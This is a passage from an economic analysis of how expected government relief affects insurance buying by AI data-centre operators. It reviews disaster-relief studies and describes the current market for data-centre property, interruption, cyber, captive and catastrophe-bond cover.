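If the state owns the cluster, relief may only move money from one public account to another. A public university that expects the treasury to replace its burned chips has little reason to pay a premium. The university can count q and r in its own decision, but for the country's taxpayers as a whole qr is zero, because they pay for the new chips either way. A national government deciding whether to insure should therefore use the original formula, while an economist predicting what the university will do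 should use the one with relief. The same applies when a city or province owns a cluster and expects help from the national government.

### Ways to limit charity hazard

One remedy is for the state to charge for relief in advance. The expected relief in the developer's case is 30% of $25 million, or $7.5 million a year. If the state charged uninsured operators this amount and b stayed at $12 million, going without insurance would again cost the developer $37 million, so it would buy insurance. A fee that insured operators also had to pay wouldn't change the decision.

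The state has to know the risk to set the fee correctly. Trout points out that the American scheme for nuclear plants multiplied each plant's maximum power by a fixed rate. Operators could lower that fee only by building a smaller plant, so the fee gave them no reason to run a plant more safely. Trout proposes tying AI fees to estimates of risk. Charging a fee may also make help more likely, because an operator that has paid for years has a strong claim to help. If the probability of help, q, rose from 0.5 to 1, the fair fee would double to $15 million.

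Compulsory insurance means the government doesn't have to refuse anyone relief. Kaplow prefers it to relief even for people who underestimate their risk. In his example, someone thinking of building on a flood plain would see the danger in the premium before building. But a law can't make insurers sell cover they don't offer. The largest insurance bundles typically stop at $8.5 billion, so a rule requiring full cover for a $25 billion cluster might prevent anyone from building it. And if insurers can't observe precautions, compulsory cover can make operators less careful.

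The state could also help only those who had bought a certain amount of insurance. An operator that went uninsured would then forfeit its relief, which reverses the incentive in the formula. Sescon describes such conditions as the first part of the usual answer to Buchanan's problem. But the hospitals that depend on an uninsured cluster didn't choose its insurance, and the state may be unwilling to punish them for the operator's decision. It could instead pay to restore the service and take the company's shares in return. The shareholders would then gain almost nothing from the rescue, so they'd have a reason to want the company insured.

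An announced limit, such as $5 billion per event, would reduce r for the largest losses, but the legislature can raise the limit after a disaster. Sescon explains Buchanan's suggestion to give the decision to an agent with instructions fixed in advance. An independent relief agency might refuse relief more easily than a minister would, but the legislature could still approve the money itself.

Even a state that had credibly ruled out rescues would still need liability or safety rules to address harm to others. Dijkstra (2006), in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, finds that a giver who moves first can generally get her best outcome only if each recipient's action directly affects nobody's payoff but his own. Buying fire insurance for a cluster comes close to meeting this condition, but testing a model for dangerous behaviour doesn't, because the benefits go mostly to strangers.

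Some kinds of help don't weaken effort. Sescon argues that the Samaritan's dilemma arises only when help replaces the beneficiary's own work. In one of his examples, a farmer who works four hours a day cuts back to two when he receives enough food to more than cover his family's shortfall. If he has spare land and instead receives a small tractor and training, he works eight. Similarly, a government-funded fire station next to a cluster would make the operator's own sprinklers and alarms more useful, although the station might still replace some private spending on fire crews.

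### The case for relief

All of this assumes that the operator could have bought insurance. There may be no policy to buy for the part of a $25 billion loss above $8.5 billion, so expecting relief can't reduce cover for that part. It can still make the operator less careful, as in the battery example.

In *A General Rationale for a Governmental Role*, Shavell argues for relief even when private insurance works perfectly. Suppose a flood costs each of a town's 1,000 households $30,000. They can't insure one another, because they all need money at the same time. But if the town has collected $10 million in taxes for a new park, it can cancel the park and give each household $10,000, which they probably need more than the park. Shavell proves that when enough people suffer losses at once, moving some money from public services to victims makes everyone better off on average.

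Shavell assumes that losses happen by chance, so relief can't make anyone careless, but he acknowledges that moral hazard is a serious problem and that relief generally makes it worse. In a 2011 draft of *A General Rationale for a Governmental Role*, he suggests that subsidised insurance might handle moral hazard better than direct relief, because premiums can depend on behaviour. Direct relief might work better for people who underestimate their risk, since they don't have to foresee a disaster to receive it.

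Shavell's argument fits some AI losses much better than others. If a model emptied millions of bank accounts in one week, victims across the country would need money at once and insurers might be unable to pay, whereas a fire at one cluster would mostly hurt shareholders and lenders. Kaplow notes that a company with diversified owners may be nearly indifferent to risk, in which case relief weakens its incentives and does almost nothing to spread risk.

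The state may also bear the loss more cheaply than an insurer. It can borrow after a disaster and repay the debt through taxes over many years, while an insurer has to hold capital beforehand and charge policyholders for it. This matters in the developer's case if relief lowers b to $8.4 million. Insurance costs $35 million a year. Without it, the developer's own costs are $25.9 million and the expected cost to taxpayers is $7.5 million, a total of $33.4 million. Relief then saves $1.6 million a year compared with insurance, provided that it costs nothing to administer, collecting the taxes does not harm the economy and the developer remains equally careful. Kaplow's model rules out this saving because its insurers charge no loading, though he accepts that administrative costs could justify relief in some cases. He doubts that governments are generally better than financial markets at absorbing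 risk.

### Choosing values for q and r

The value of r depends on whose behaviour the formula is meant to predict, because r is the share of that party's loss that the state would cover. If the state rebuilds a cluster but takes the company's shares, r may be high for the lenders and close to zero for the shareholders.

The value of r also depends on the form of the relief. Suppose the state lends the developer $15 billion for ten years at 2 percentage points below the market rate. The developer saves $300 million a year in interest, which is worth about $2.3 billion today at a discount rate of 5%. That makes r about 0.09, whereas counting the full loan as relief would make it 0.6.

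A reasonable starting estimate for q is the share of similar failures in which a government paid. The count has to include companies that failed without help, which are easier to forget than famous rescues. The analyst can then adjust this estimate for how many people depend on the cluster, whether other operators could replace it quickly and how popular the company is. A company's statement that it doesn't want a rescue is weak evidence, since it may change its position after a fire. A rough estimate is enough, because the developer's decision depends on whether qr is above or below 8%, or about 5% if b shrinks in proportion to the uninsured loss.

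Both q and r may rise with the size of the loss. Few people outside the company would notice a $500 million fire, but the loss of a whole cluster could stop payments or close hospitals, and refusing to help would do the country more harm. The next table uses invented values to show how quickly the product can grow.

| Size of the loss | Chance of relief (q) | Share paid (r) | Expected share (qr) |
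| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 million | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| $5 billion | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| $25 billion | 50% | 60% | 30% |

An operator with these beliefs might pay for small losses itself, insure the middle layers and leave the largest losses to the state, though those are the losses it would most want to insure if it expected no relief. The operator also has a reason to make its cluster hard to do without, because each hospital or bank that comes to depend on it makes a rescue more likely. However, a small country may be unable to find $15 billion for a rescue, and a disaster that hits several clusters at once could strain even a large country's budget.

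Relief that a developer only hopes for is worth less than a contract with the same average payout. Suppose one developer has a contract that will certainly pay $7.5 billion if its $25 billion cluster burns down, while another has an even chance of receiving $15 billion in public relief, so the expected payout is the same. Suppose also that either would go bankrupt if it had to bear more than $20 billion of losses. The developer with the contract bears $17.5 billion and always survives, but the other has a 50% chance of receiving no relief, bearing the full $25 billion and going bankrupt.

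An insured operator can sue an insurer that refuses to pay, but an operator usually has no legal claim against a state that declines to rescue it. Public relief may also come late. An idle one-gigawatt site loses roughly $23 million a day, so an operator that waited six months for a legislature to act would lose about $4.2 billion.

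## Studies of disaster relief and insurance buying

Economists have tested for charity hazard mostly among households and farmers, who face frequent disasters and often receive public money afterwards. The results conflict, partly because it's hard to separate the effect of relief from the effect of the disaster that prompted it. *Charity hazard in climate adaptation* (Roeckert, Mogge and colleagues, 2026) lists studies from the United States, the Netherlands, Italy, Germany and Austria in which relief reduced demand for insurance, one from Vietnam that found no effect, and others from Germany and the United States in which demand rose.

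### Why relief and insurance rise together

Browne and Hoyt (2000), in *The Demand for Flood Insurance*, studied 1983 to 1993 records from the National Flood Insurance Program, the federal scheme that insures American homes against floods. They found that income and price influenced how much insurance people bought, and that purchases in a state closely tracked its flood losses from the previous year. According to *Uncertainty of Governmental Relief and the Crowding out of Insurance* (Raschky, Schwarze and colleagues, 2010), the study also linked more relief to more insurance, the opposite of what charity hazard predicts. Browne and Hoyt suggested that places exposed to floods may both buy more insurance and receive more aid.

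Comparing insurance rates between places that receive relief and places that don't can be badly misleading. Suppose half the households in a river county would buy flood insurance if they expected no relief, and the prospect of relief lowers that to 40%. In a hill county that never floods and never receives relief, 5% buy it. The prospect of relief reduced the number of policyholders in the river county by a fifth, yet its insurance rate is still eight times the hill county's.

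*Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* finds that a federal payout in a county raised the number of flood policies by 5.2% the following year and their total insured value by 4.6%. Comparing each county with itself over time removes permanent differences, such as being near a river, but not the effect of the flood itself, which frightens people into buying insurance in the same year that it brings in aid. Recipients of federal aid also often have to buy a policy. Fear and this requirement could explain much of the rise.

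Later studies therefore look for what economists call an instrument, something that changes the amount of relief but has no other effect on insurance. Politics is a common choice, because extra aid given to win a county's votes has nothing to do with the county's weather.

### Crop insurance

American farming suits this method because Congress paid farmers disaster aid every year from 1990 to 2010, averaging $1.8 billion a year, while also subsidising their crop insurance. Deryugina and Kirwan studied US counties from 1990 to 2011 in *Does the Samaritan's Dilemma Matter?* (2016 working paper, published in a journal in 2018). A simple comparison again gave the wrong sign, with farmers spending slightly more on insurance where disaster payments were higher.

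Deryugina and Kirwan's instrument was the share of a county's voters who had backed a third-party candidate in the last presidential election. Such voters have weak ties to both main parties, so politicians have more to gain from courting them. A rise of one standard deviation in this share increased disaster payments by about a third. When they used only this politically driven part of the payments, the estimated effect of aid on premium spending changed from positive to negative. A 10% rise in expected aid cut farmers' own spending on premiums by about 2%.

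Farmers who expected more disaster aid moved to cheaper policies but didn't insure fewer acres. For every 1% rise in expected aid, the number of the most generous policies fell by about 1.2%, while the number of the least generous rose by about 0.2%. This was sensible under the rules, because insured farmers could usually collect disaster payments on top of their insurance until the total, including the value of any surviving crop, reached 95% of the value of a normal year's crop. A cheaper policy left room for more disaster aid and still gave the farmer some protection if Congress paid nothing.

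Farmers also spent less on labour and fertiliser when they expected more aid, and the value of the crop per acre fell slightly. This is consistent with Kaplow's argument that relief leads people to take less care as well as buy less insurance, although some farmers may have switched to crops that needed less of these inputs.

The estimate assumes that third-party voting has no other connection with crop insurance. A local slump in farming could break that assumption by making farmers both angry with the two main parties and short of money for premiums. Deryugina and Kirwan control for farm income, and they get similar results in counties where farming never provided more than 5% of jobs, so the problem is probably small. They also had to use actual payments in place of the payments farmers expected, and they think this makes their estimate smaller than the true effect.

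### Grants and loans to flooded households

Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018), in *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?*, studied household flood insurance in the United States from 2000 to 2011. They examined the two main kinds of federal aid to households, grants and low-interest loans, separately and used instrumental variables to isolate the effect of the grants. Grants reduced average coverage in the following year by $4,000 to $5,000, or about 3%, which was more than the average grant of $2,984.

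Loans had no systematic effect, which makes sense if households count only the subsidy in a loan as aid. By that measure, the $15 billion rescue loan in the developer's case was worth only about $2.3 billion to the company.

The number of households with insurance didn't fall after grants either, but Kousky and colleagues think this is probably because grant recipients had to buy a policy. Their study therefore can't show how many people would drop insurance if they were free to. It also can't show the effect of much larger grants. *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Reduce the Demand for Insurance Protection?*, a summary of earlier findings, reports that the effect grew with the size of the grant. An extra $1,000 on the average grant in a ZIP code reduced average coverage there by up to $6,000.

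### Predictable and unpredictable relief

Austria helps flood victims through a permanent disaster fund, set up in 1966, that normally pays 20% to 30% of a household's loss. Germany decides on aid after each flood, and the payments can be generous if the flood comes before an election. Raschky and colleagues (2013) expected Austria's system to reduce insurance buying more than Germany's, because people can rely on receiving the aid.

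The 2010 version used telephone interviews with 223 households in Tyrol and Upper Bavaria after the 2005 floods. Interviewers asked how much people would pay for full insurance against natural hazards, and whether flood relief was the government's job. The coefficients in the preferred model suggest that Bavarians who thought it was the government's job would pay roughly half as much as those who didn't, and that Tyroleans who thought so would pay about 90% less than those who didn't.

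Those percentages are imprecise because they come from small groups. Only about 65 of the households were Austrian, and only about 49 people in the two countries together thought relief was the government's job. The survey also recorded what people said they would pay, which may differ from what they would actually pay. And people who dislike paying for insurance may be more inclined to say that the government should pay, in which case their attitude to insurance would be causing their belief about relief, rather than the reverse.

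A laboratory test avoids some of these problems because the experimenter sets the chance of relief. *An experimental study of charity hazard (2019)* found that government compensation reduced demand for flood insurance, whether the compensation was certain or left to chance. Making relief uncertain may therefore not be enough to keep people insured.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Roeckert and colleagues used a randomised trial in western Mongolia, where extreme winters can kill large numbers of livestock. In March 2021 the aid organisation People in Need sent cash to herding households that researchers had chosen at random, an average of $238 each. A typical annual premium for livestock insurance was $37, and households could buy cover for the next winter until the end of June.

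In the control group, 15% of households bought insurance. The cash raised that share by an estimated 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to +10). This rules out a large drop in demand, although a 2-point fall would still mean losing more than one buyer in eight. Among households that had bought insurance the year before, those that received cash were 17 points more likely to buy it again, but that estimate is very imprecise.

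The trial is a weaker test of charity hazard than its design suggests. Recipients knew they had been chosen at random, so they had little reason to expect the same help next time. The cash also made a premium easier to afford, which could hide a drop in demand for insurance.

*Disaster Aid and Support for Mandatory Insurance* (Garbarino, Möhrle and colleagues, 2025) tested expectations of government aid directly in an experiment with German households. The households expected little aid after a severe flood. When they learned how much the government had paid in the past, they expected more and became more supportive of compulsory insurance. Telling them that the government had announced cuts to flood aid did not significantly change their expectations. The experiment measured opinions, so it can't show whether anyone bought less insurance because they expected more aid.

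American farmers had good reason to doubt announcements of this kind. In 1994 Congress made emergency farm aid harder to approve and required farmers who received other government support to carry basic crop insurance. Congressman Larry Combest said this meant "an end to emergency spending for agricultural disasters", in a speech quoted by Deryugina and Kirwan. Congress dropped the insurance requirement after a year and resumed emergency payments in 1998.

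### Aid for public buildings

A city or state university that owns a cluster is more like the owner of a damaged school or hospital than like a farmer. In the United States, such owners can apply to Public Assistance, a Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) programme that pays at least 75% of the eligible cost of repairing public facilities after a major disaster. State, local and tribal governments and some private nonprofit organisations qualify, but companies such as Crusoe or Oracle don't.

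Suppose a flood does $400 million of damage to a state university's cluster, all of it eligible for FEMA aid. FEMA subtracts any insurance payment before it calculates its share.

| Who pays | No insurance | $200 million policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurer | nothing | $200 million |
| Federal government | $300 million | $150 million |
| University | $100 million | $50 million |

The insurer pays $200 million, but the university is only $50 million better off. The other $150 million benefits federal taxpayers, who paid none of the premium. In the earlier formula, r is 0.75 and q is the chance that the president declares a major disaster. If q is 0.5, the university can expect the federal government to cover 37.5% of an uninsured loss, far above the 8% at which the indebted developer stopped buying insurance.

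q would be close to zero for some losses. The law allows a declaration for a natural catastrophe, or for a fire, flood or explosion from any cause, if the damage is more than state and local governments can handle. A regional flood could easily qualify, but a battery fire at one university probably wouldn't. The programme is also for repairing facilities, so it offers little to a third party whose bank account a model has emptied.

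To limit charity hazard, Congress requires an owner that accepts Public Assistance for a building to insure it against the same kind of disaster in future, usually for at least the amount of the eligible damage. If the owner doesn't, it can't receive federal aid for that building the next time. The law makes allowances where insurance isn't reasonably available, and a state can choose to insure itself.

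Because the duty to insure begins only after the first payment, an owner can go uninsured until its first disaster with almost no penalty. The deduction for uninsured buildings in mapped flood zones is based on what a federal flood policy would have paid, which is at most $500,000 for a building and $500,000 for its contents. The duty still does some good for a school on a river, which may flood several times in fifty years, but a cluster with a 0.1% annual chance of destruction will probably be obsolete long before it has a second loss.

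The duty also needs enforcement. In 2011 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, found weaknesses in how FEMA and the states tracked which owners had to insure and whether they had kept up their policies. If nobody checks until the next disaster, officials can enforce the duty only by refusing to rebuild an uninsured school or hospital, so they face the Samaritan's dilemma again.

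Federal aid became less predictable in 2025. President Trump set up a council in January to review FEMA and later said he wanted to move more responsibility for disasters to the states. In April FEMA cancelled its main grant programme for reducing damage in advance, and a group of states challenged the decision in court. A bill in the House of Representatives would give a larger federal share of repair costs to states that had done more to reduce their risks. For a public owner, a smaller federal share lowers r and slower or rarer declarations lower q, and both would make insurance more attractive. But the German experiment and the history of farm aid suggest that owners may not believe in cuts until a government has refused to pay.

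There is little direct evidence on how governments respond to relief. Larger Public Assistance grants appear to reduce flood insurance among households in the same county, but that doesn't show how the county insures its own buildings. Deryugina and Kirwan describe a study by Raschky and Schwindt of how foreign aid affects deaths from natural disasters in the countries that receive it. The study found that more aid led to more deaths from storms, possibly because governments had prepared less, but it found no such effect for floods or earthquakes.

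### From farms and households to clusters

No known study covers charity hazard among cluster operators. There are too few operators for the methods used to study thousands of farms, and their clusters have had too few disasters to compare. The existing studies give good reason to think that relief can reduce insurance buying, but they are much less useful for estimating how large the reduction would be for a $25 billion cluster.

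The crop insurance estimate doesn't apply directly to an operator, because it describes small changes in payments that farmers already received regularly, while an operator would be considering a single rescue that might never come. Farmers could also collect disaster payments on top of their insurance, so it made sense to keep a cheap policy. An operator that would lose its chance of a rescue by insuring has more reason to go without insurance. If public money would cover only losses above the insured amount, the operator would behave more like the farmers and cut the top layers of its cover.

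Several differences suggest charity hazard could be stronger among operators. Many households don't expect relief. The German experiment found low expectations of relief, and Raschky and colleagues cite a 1978 survey in which most American homeowners in hazardous areas didn't anticipate federal aid. An operator can pay lawyers and lobbyists to find out how likely a rescue is, and perhaps to make it more likely. It also must pay the full premium, while the government paid about two-thirds of the cost of farmers' crop insurance.

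Lenders, however, can push operators to buy insurance by refusing to finance uninsured sites. Operators also lack the farmers' long record of annual payments, so they have less basis for a high estimate of q. Their visibility could lower it further, because a government can send $3,000 each to thousands of flooded families with little controversy but would have to defend a $15 billion payment to one well-known technology company.

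## Insurance available for buildings, chips and lost computing time

An operator insuring its cluster still has to find insurers willing to sell it enough cover. The $8.5 billion ceiling in the earlier examples comes from an Economist article that Hindustan Times carried in September 2026. The figure is for the largest insurance packages for projects worth up to $25 billion, so those packages may cover only about a third of a project's value. Other 2026 estimates range from $1.5 billion to $15 billion, mostly because they measure different things.

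### How much cover one site can get

The lowest figures are for sites under construction. In ENR's *Billions of Dollars in Data Center Construction Risk Is Uninsured*, Sedat Kunt, who leads the builders' risk practice at the insurance broker Marsh, says that Marsh's policies for very large data centres usually have limits between $1.5 billion and $3.5 billion. He knows of only three policies in the industry above $5 billion. Owners often want these policies to include delay-in-startup cover, which replaces lost income if a fire or storm postpones the opening. The lost rent can come close to the cost of construction, so insurers offer lower limits when they have to cover it too. Kunt says they could provide $8 billion or $9 billion without delay cover.

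Some brokers have also set up facilities, in which a group of insurers agrees in advance to jointly insure projects the broker brings. Marsh's facility offers up to $2.7 billion per project, and Aon raised the capacity of its facility from $3.5 billion in April to $5 billion in July (Aon, 2026). An owner can buy additional cover from other insurers. In July, the broker Willis estimated that the whole market could provide up to $15 billion for a large project, according to InsuranceERM's *Data centre insurance capacity hits $15bn but fresh cedant approach needed* (2026).

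In *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks*, first issued in April 2026, S&P Global Ratings expects the value of a data centre site to reach $20 billion to $30 billion, while a large insurer may offer a few billion dollars of cover at most. S&P analyst Patricia Kwan told ENR that insurance covers "only a third, maybe at best half" of a campus's total value. In March 2026, Swiss Re judged in *Insuring AI* that the industry could cover only a fraction of a $20 billion construction project at competitive rates. According to Insurance Journal's *AM Best* (2026), the rating agency AM Best gave no ceiling but said data centres need cover beyond anything property and casualty insurers had previously experienced.

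Coverage depends heavily on the stage of the project. Most construction policies cover only the basic building, and a separate operating policy takes over once the owner or tenant installs the computing hardware. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $14 billion without its computing hardware and $44 billion with it. A limit of $8.5 billion would cover about 60% of the cost before the hardware is installed and 19% afterward.

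Estimates of premiums vary too. S&P Global Ratings expects data centres to bring insurers $10 billion of new premiums in 2026, twice what the world's aviation insurers collect in a year. Swiss Re, citing Aon, expects annual premiums to rise from $10.6 billion to $24.2 billion by 2030. Steady growth between those figures would produce about $83 billion over the five years from 2026. Ivan Gonzalez, who heads Swiss Re's corporate insurance business, gave a similar upper estimate of $90 billion in Reinsurance News, and thought insurers would need $200 billion to $400 billion of capital to support those premiums. Insurance Insider's *Data centre dispatches* cites a much higher Aon forecast of $134 billion for the same five years. But it also quotes Evan Greenberg, chief executive of the insurer Chubb, warning the industry not to be "overly breathless" about data centres.

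### From total value to the owner's share

To insure a finished campus, the owner first adds up the value of its buildings, chips, power equipment and expected income. Engineers then estimate the probable maximum loss separately for fire and for tornadoes, because most of the largest American campuses are in tornado country. Kunt says he would start with a $2.5 billion limit for a $10 billion project and adjust it after detailed modelling.

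The broker then divides that limit among insurers. Some may take a whole layer, while others join a quota share, in which each insurer pays a fixed percentage of every loss. An insurer with 10% of a $2 billion layer would owe at most $200 million, and it might pass half of that to a reinsurer. The owner pays the retention and any loss above the limit.

A hypothetical $25 billion campus has eight buildings worth $2.5 billion each and $5 billion of shared power and cooling equipment. Engineers think a tornado could destroy two buildings and $1 billion of the shared equipment, so the owner insures losses up to $6 billion and bears the first $100 million itself.

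| Event | Damage | Insurers pay | Owner pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A battery fire destroys one building | $2.5 billion | $2.4 billion | $100 million |
| A tornado destroys two buildings and $1 billion of shared equipment | $6 billion | $5.9 billion | $100 million |
| A tornado destroys five buildings and $3.5 billion of shared equipment | $16 billion | $5.9 billion | $10.1 billion |

The owner is almost fully insured against the first two events but has very little cover for the third, which is the most likely to bankrupt it.

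Engineers have some reason to leave out the third event. Jimmy Keime, who heads engineering and nuclear insurance at Swiss Re, considers a total loss very unlikely, according to Asia Insurance Post. But he says a natural catastrophe could cause close to $10 billion of losses at a single site, more than the largest packages typically cover. Swiss Re warns that estimates of the probable maximum loss from accidents such as fires usually assume damage to one building or part of it. A tornado and its debris can cross a campus and hit several buildings, even if they are far enough apart to stop a fire from spreading.

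Leaving the extreme loss uninsured can still make sense for the owner. Suppose the chance of the $16 billion loss is 1 in 10,000 per year. Insurance on the top $10 billion would then pay out an average of $1 million a year. If the insurer charges 0.1% of the amount covered, to pay for the capital it has to keep available, the premium is $10 million a year. The indebted developer from the earlier example faced another $12 billion of bankruptcy and other costs if it lost its cluster uninsured, but it would still be worth paying at most $2.2 million a year for the extra cover. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, it would be worth paying up to $22 million.

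### What can damage a campus

Tornadoes worry insurers partly because stronger construction offers only limited protection. Karen Clark, who runs a risk-modelling company, says in Hindustan Times' *The next big opportunity in data centers* that developers can't protect a site from the most severe tornadoes, so "You're betting on the probability." Swiss Re is the source of the often-repeated figure that about 40% of American data-center capacity is in tornado zones. It counts capacity in places that have tornadoes rated EF1 or stronger on at least three days a year. EF1 is the second-lowest of six ratings, and most of those tornadoes would not flatten a campus. The figure also includes planned sites, and companies may never build some of them.

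More than a quarter of American data centre capacity could be in places with at least three days of large hail a year. Data centres have wide, low-sloped roofs with many openings for pipes and cables. If hail breaks through, water can reach equipment that even humidity can damage. Some essential equipment is also outdoors. Flooding is easier to avoid because companies can choose not to build on flood plains, but flash floods are hard to predict.

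Swiss Re cites a 15-year study by the insurer FM in which fires made up 10.9% of loss events at data centres but 42.3% of the cost. The average fire therefore cost about six times as much as the average loss of another kind. Most of those years were before operators began putting lithium batteries inside server racks. In January 2026, FM raised its recommended fire resistance for walls in new data centres from one hour to two.

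Liquids caused nearly 24% of the costs in FM's figures, partly through sprinklers that went off during fires and partly through leaks in newer cooling systems. AI chips give off so much heat that operators now pipe liquid directly to them, and contractors without data centre experience may install the pipes badly.

Power failures are the most common cause of data centre outages, accounting for 45% in a 2025 Uptime Institute survey. Some developers that can't wait for a grid connection now build power stations on site. Swiss Re cites reports that about 30% of planned American data centre capacity could have one. Generating power on site makes a data centre less dependent on the grid, but it puts fuel, generators and sometimes large batteries near the buildings.

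One storm can also hit several campuses, because developers build them close together. In Abilene and Virginia, for example, several sites lie within about 20 miles of each other, according to Swiss Re. An analysis by the insurer MS Amlin found that more than half of planned American projects, worth about $670 billion, are in states at high risk of severe storms, tornadoes and hail (cited in Rosanes, 2026, *AM Best warns P&C insurers to rethink data center coverage*).

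An insurer may not know how much it could lose at one address, because the building's owner, the tenant with the chips and the power company can each buy a separate policy. If the same insurer has sold them $500 million, $500 million and $300 million of cover, one tornado could cost it $1.3 billion. Caroline St. Clair of Aon told ENR that the combined values at one campus can easily exceed $50 billion.

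### When the chips sit idle

AM Best considers business interruption, the income a company loses while it can't operate, potentially the most important type of cover for data centre owners. Standard policies also fit this risk worst, because they usually pay for lost income only if physical damage caused the interruption. If an employee switches off the power by mistake and the cluster stops for a day without being damaged, the policy may pay nothing. Hamish Ravindran of the broker Howden called outages "a huge uninsured gap" in October 2026. In The Business Times' *US$7 trillion data-centre boom is creating gaps in insurance cover in Apac*, he says only three insurers had come close to a solution in his 18 months of searching.

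Even when there is damage, the owner of an idle one-gigawatt site bears about $23 million of costs during a 24-hour waiting period. That is a small part of the cost of a six-month outage, but the policy would pay nothing for a ten-hour one. Penalties owed to customers can also be uninsured. Carrier Management, an insurance trade magazine, reports that demand for cover against broken service agreements exceeds supply.

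The coverage limit matters more in a long outage. Andy Hendrix of the insurer Westfield Specialty says in Rosanes' article that brokers have asked for $1 billion to $2 billion of income cover at single sites. At a loss of $23 million a day, $2 billion of cover would last about 87 days.

Repairs could easily take longer. Servers, cooling units and power equipment can take months to arrive, and some custom parts have no substitute. Wilde (2026), in *Data Center Insurance Boom May Obscure Claims' Difficulty*, warns that damage that takes weeks to repair in an ordinary building could close a data centre for far longer. AI chips are also in short supply, and an insurance payout doesn't give the owner priority with the manufacturer.

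Wilde, a lawyer who writes from the buyer's side, points to two more restrictions. Cover for lost income usually ends when the owner has restored the property, although customers who left during the outage may never come back. Policies also often set a much lower limit for losses caused by damage at another company's site. Suppose a fire at a utility's substation cuts power to a cluster and costs the cluster's operator $800 million. The operator might have $1 billion of interruption cover but only $50 million for losses that start at a supplier, so it would bear the other $750 million itself.

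### Cyberattacks, war and disputed claims

Many property policies exclude losses from cyberattacks, and separate cyber policies may not pay for physical damage. An attacker who shut down a cluster's cooling and overheated its chips could therefore cause a loss that neither policy covers. Insurers call uncertainty about which policy covers such a loss "silent cyber". An operator can ask its property insurer to cover physical damage from cyberattacks, or its cyber insurer to cover hardware.

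War is also a common exclusion in commercial property policies. Drone strikes have hit data centres in the Gulf, where an operator would usually need separate war cover. Terrorism is a different category, and the United States has a federal scheme for it. The two exclusions can overlap if a foreign state is behind a cyberattack. The operator and its insurers may then dispute who ordered the attack as well as what happened to the chips.

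A large claim can involve dozens of insurers. If one layer's policy excludes cyber damage and the layer above it doesn't, the insurers may disagree about whether the lower layer must pay before the upper one does. Wilde advises owners to use the same wording in every layer and agree in advance on how to handle claims.

### Captives

A captive is an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Oil companies pioneered captives about fifty years ago for risks that were hard to insure, such as oil spills. *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel ‘Explosive’ Growth* (Naik, 2026) reports that more than 6,000 captives now exist, with about $240 billion in annual premiums, and that Marsh expects data centres to increase their use sharply. Marsh arranges captives for clients, so it has an interest in that forecast.

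Suppose a technology company with ten campuses pays its captive $20 million a year to cover the first $500 million of any loss. If no campus has a loss for five years, the captive has $100 million plus investment earnings. An outside insurer would have kept part of that as profit. But if a fire causes a $500 million loss in the second year, the captive has collected only $40 million, and the parent company has to provide most of the rest unless the captive bought reinsurance.

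A captive is therefore more a way to organise self-insurance than to reduce the group's risk, though it gives the company a reason to set money aside and keep good records of its losses. AM Best says the roughly 150 American captives it rates saved more than $8 billion over five years. That figure covers captives strong enough to have a rating, and losing one campus could cost more than their combined savings.

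### Parametric cover

Parametric insurance pays a fixed amount when a measurement reaches an agreed level, without requiring proof of the size of the loss. Insurers are developing it for data centre outages because it can pay even when nothing is physically damaged.

A policy might pay $1 million for every hour that a cluster is without grid power, up to $50 million. After a 20-hour blackout, the operator would receive $20 million within days or weeks. But the payment may not match the loss. If a pump fails and cooling stops while the grid is still up, the operator loses computing time but receives nothing. The operator could also receive $20 million for a blackout in which its generators kept every chip running. Basing the payment on a measurement such as hours of chip downtime would match the loss more closely, but the operator controls that measurement and the insurer might not trust it.

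### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond lets insurers pass part of their risk to investors. Suppose a reinsurer raises $500 million through a three-year bond that covers tornado damage to a group of campuses in Texas. The investors' money goes into a safe account. Each year they receive the interest on that account plus a premium from the reinsurer of, say, 5%, or $25 million. If a tornado causes more than $4 billion of damage, the account pays the reinsurer for up to $500 million of the loss above that amount, and the investors lose that money. If no such tornado happens within three years, they get all their money back. With a 1% annual chance of losing everything, they would lose $5 million a year on average, so the other $20 million of the premium is their reward for bearing the risk.

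Singh's *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* reports that in April 2026 insurers were considering catastrophe bonds of up to $1 billion for a single data centre or a group of them. The bonds would mainly cover earthquakes and hurricanes, which investors already know how to price, while tornadoes, hail and fires are harder to price. In September, newmoney's *Ομόλογα καταστροφών* reported that bonds dedicated to data centres would have to wait for suitable pricing models and standard terms.

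The size of this market is another limit. About $66 billion of catastrophe bonds are outstanding worldwide, so fully covering one $20 billion campus would take the equivalent of 30% of the market. Investors must also put up all the cover in advance, whereas a reinsurer can promise more than it holds because it doesn't expect all its policies to pay at once. Brad Adderley, a lawyer at Appleby, says in Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* (2026) that investors might provide up to half of the protection companies buy but "can't carry the whole load". By December the mood was somewhat more confident. Artemis' *ILS capital can absorb data centre exposures* (2026) reported a view expressed in an AM Best webinar that this kind of capital could absorb data centre risk, although pricing and concentration remained problems.

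### Owners that can refuse and borrowers that can't

The richest technology companies can balk at paying for full cover, according to analysts cited in a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished. Jim Bichard, chief financial officer of the insurance market Lloyd's of London, sees their self-insurance as an "amazing opportunity" to sell more policies.

A company that has borrowed against a single campus has less choice about insurance. Suppose lenders provide $14 billion for a $20 billion campus insured for $6 billion. If a storm destroys the campus, the insurance covers less than half of the loan, and the borrower may own nothing else. Lenders also prefer more cover because they receive only their agreed interest and repayment, while any savings on premiums go to the shareholders.

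Swiss Re says that lenders demand insurance limits equal to the full cost of construction, even where the probable maximum loss is much lower. If insurers won't sell that much, the borrower has to offer other protection. Carrier Management reports that extra guarantees cover shortfalls in the insurance at Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana. Other lenders may accept cash reserves or a promise of money from the project's owners. A surety bond can also compensate the client if the builder fails to finish the work, though it doesn't replace property insurance after the campus opens.

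### Whether there is enough cover

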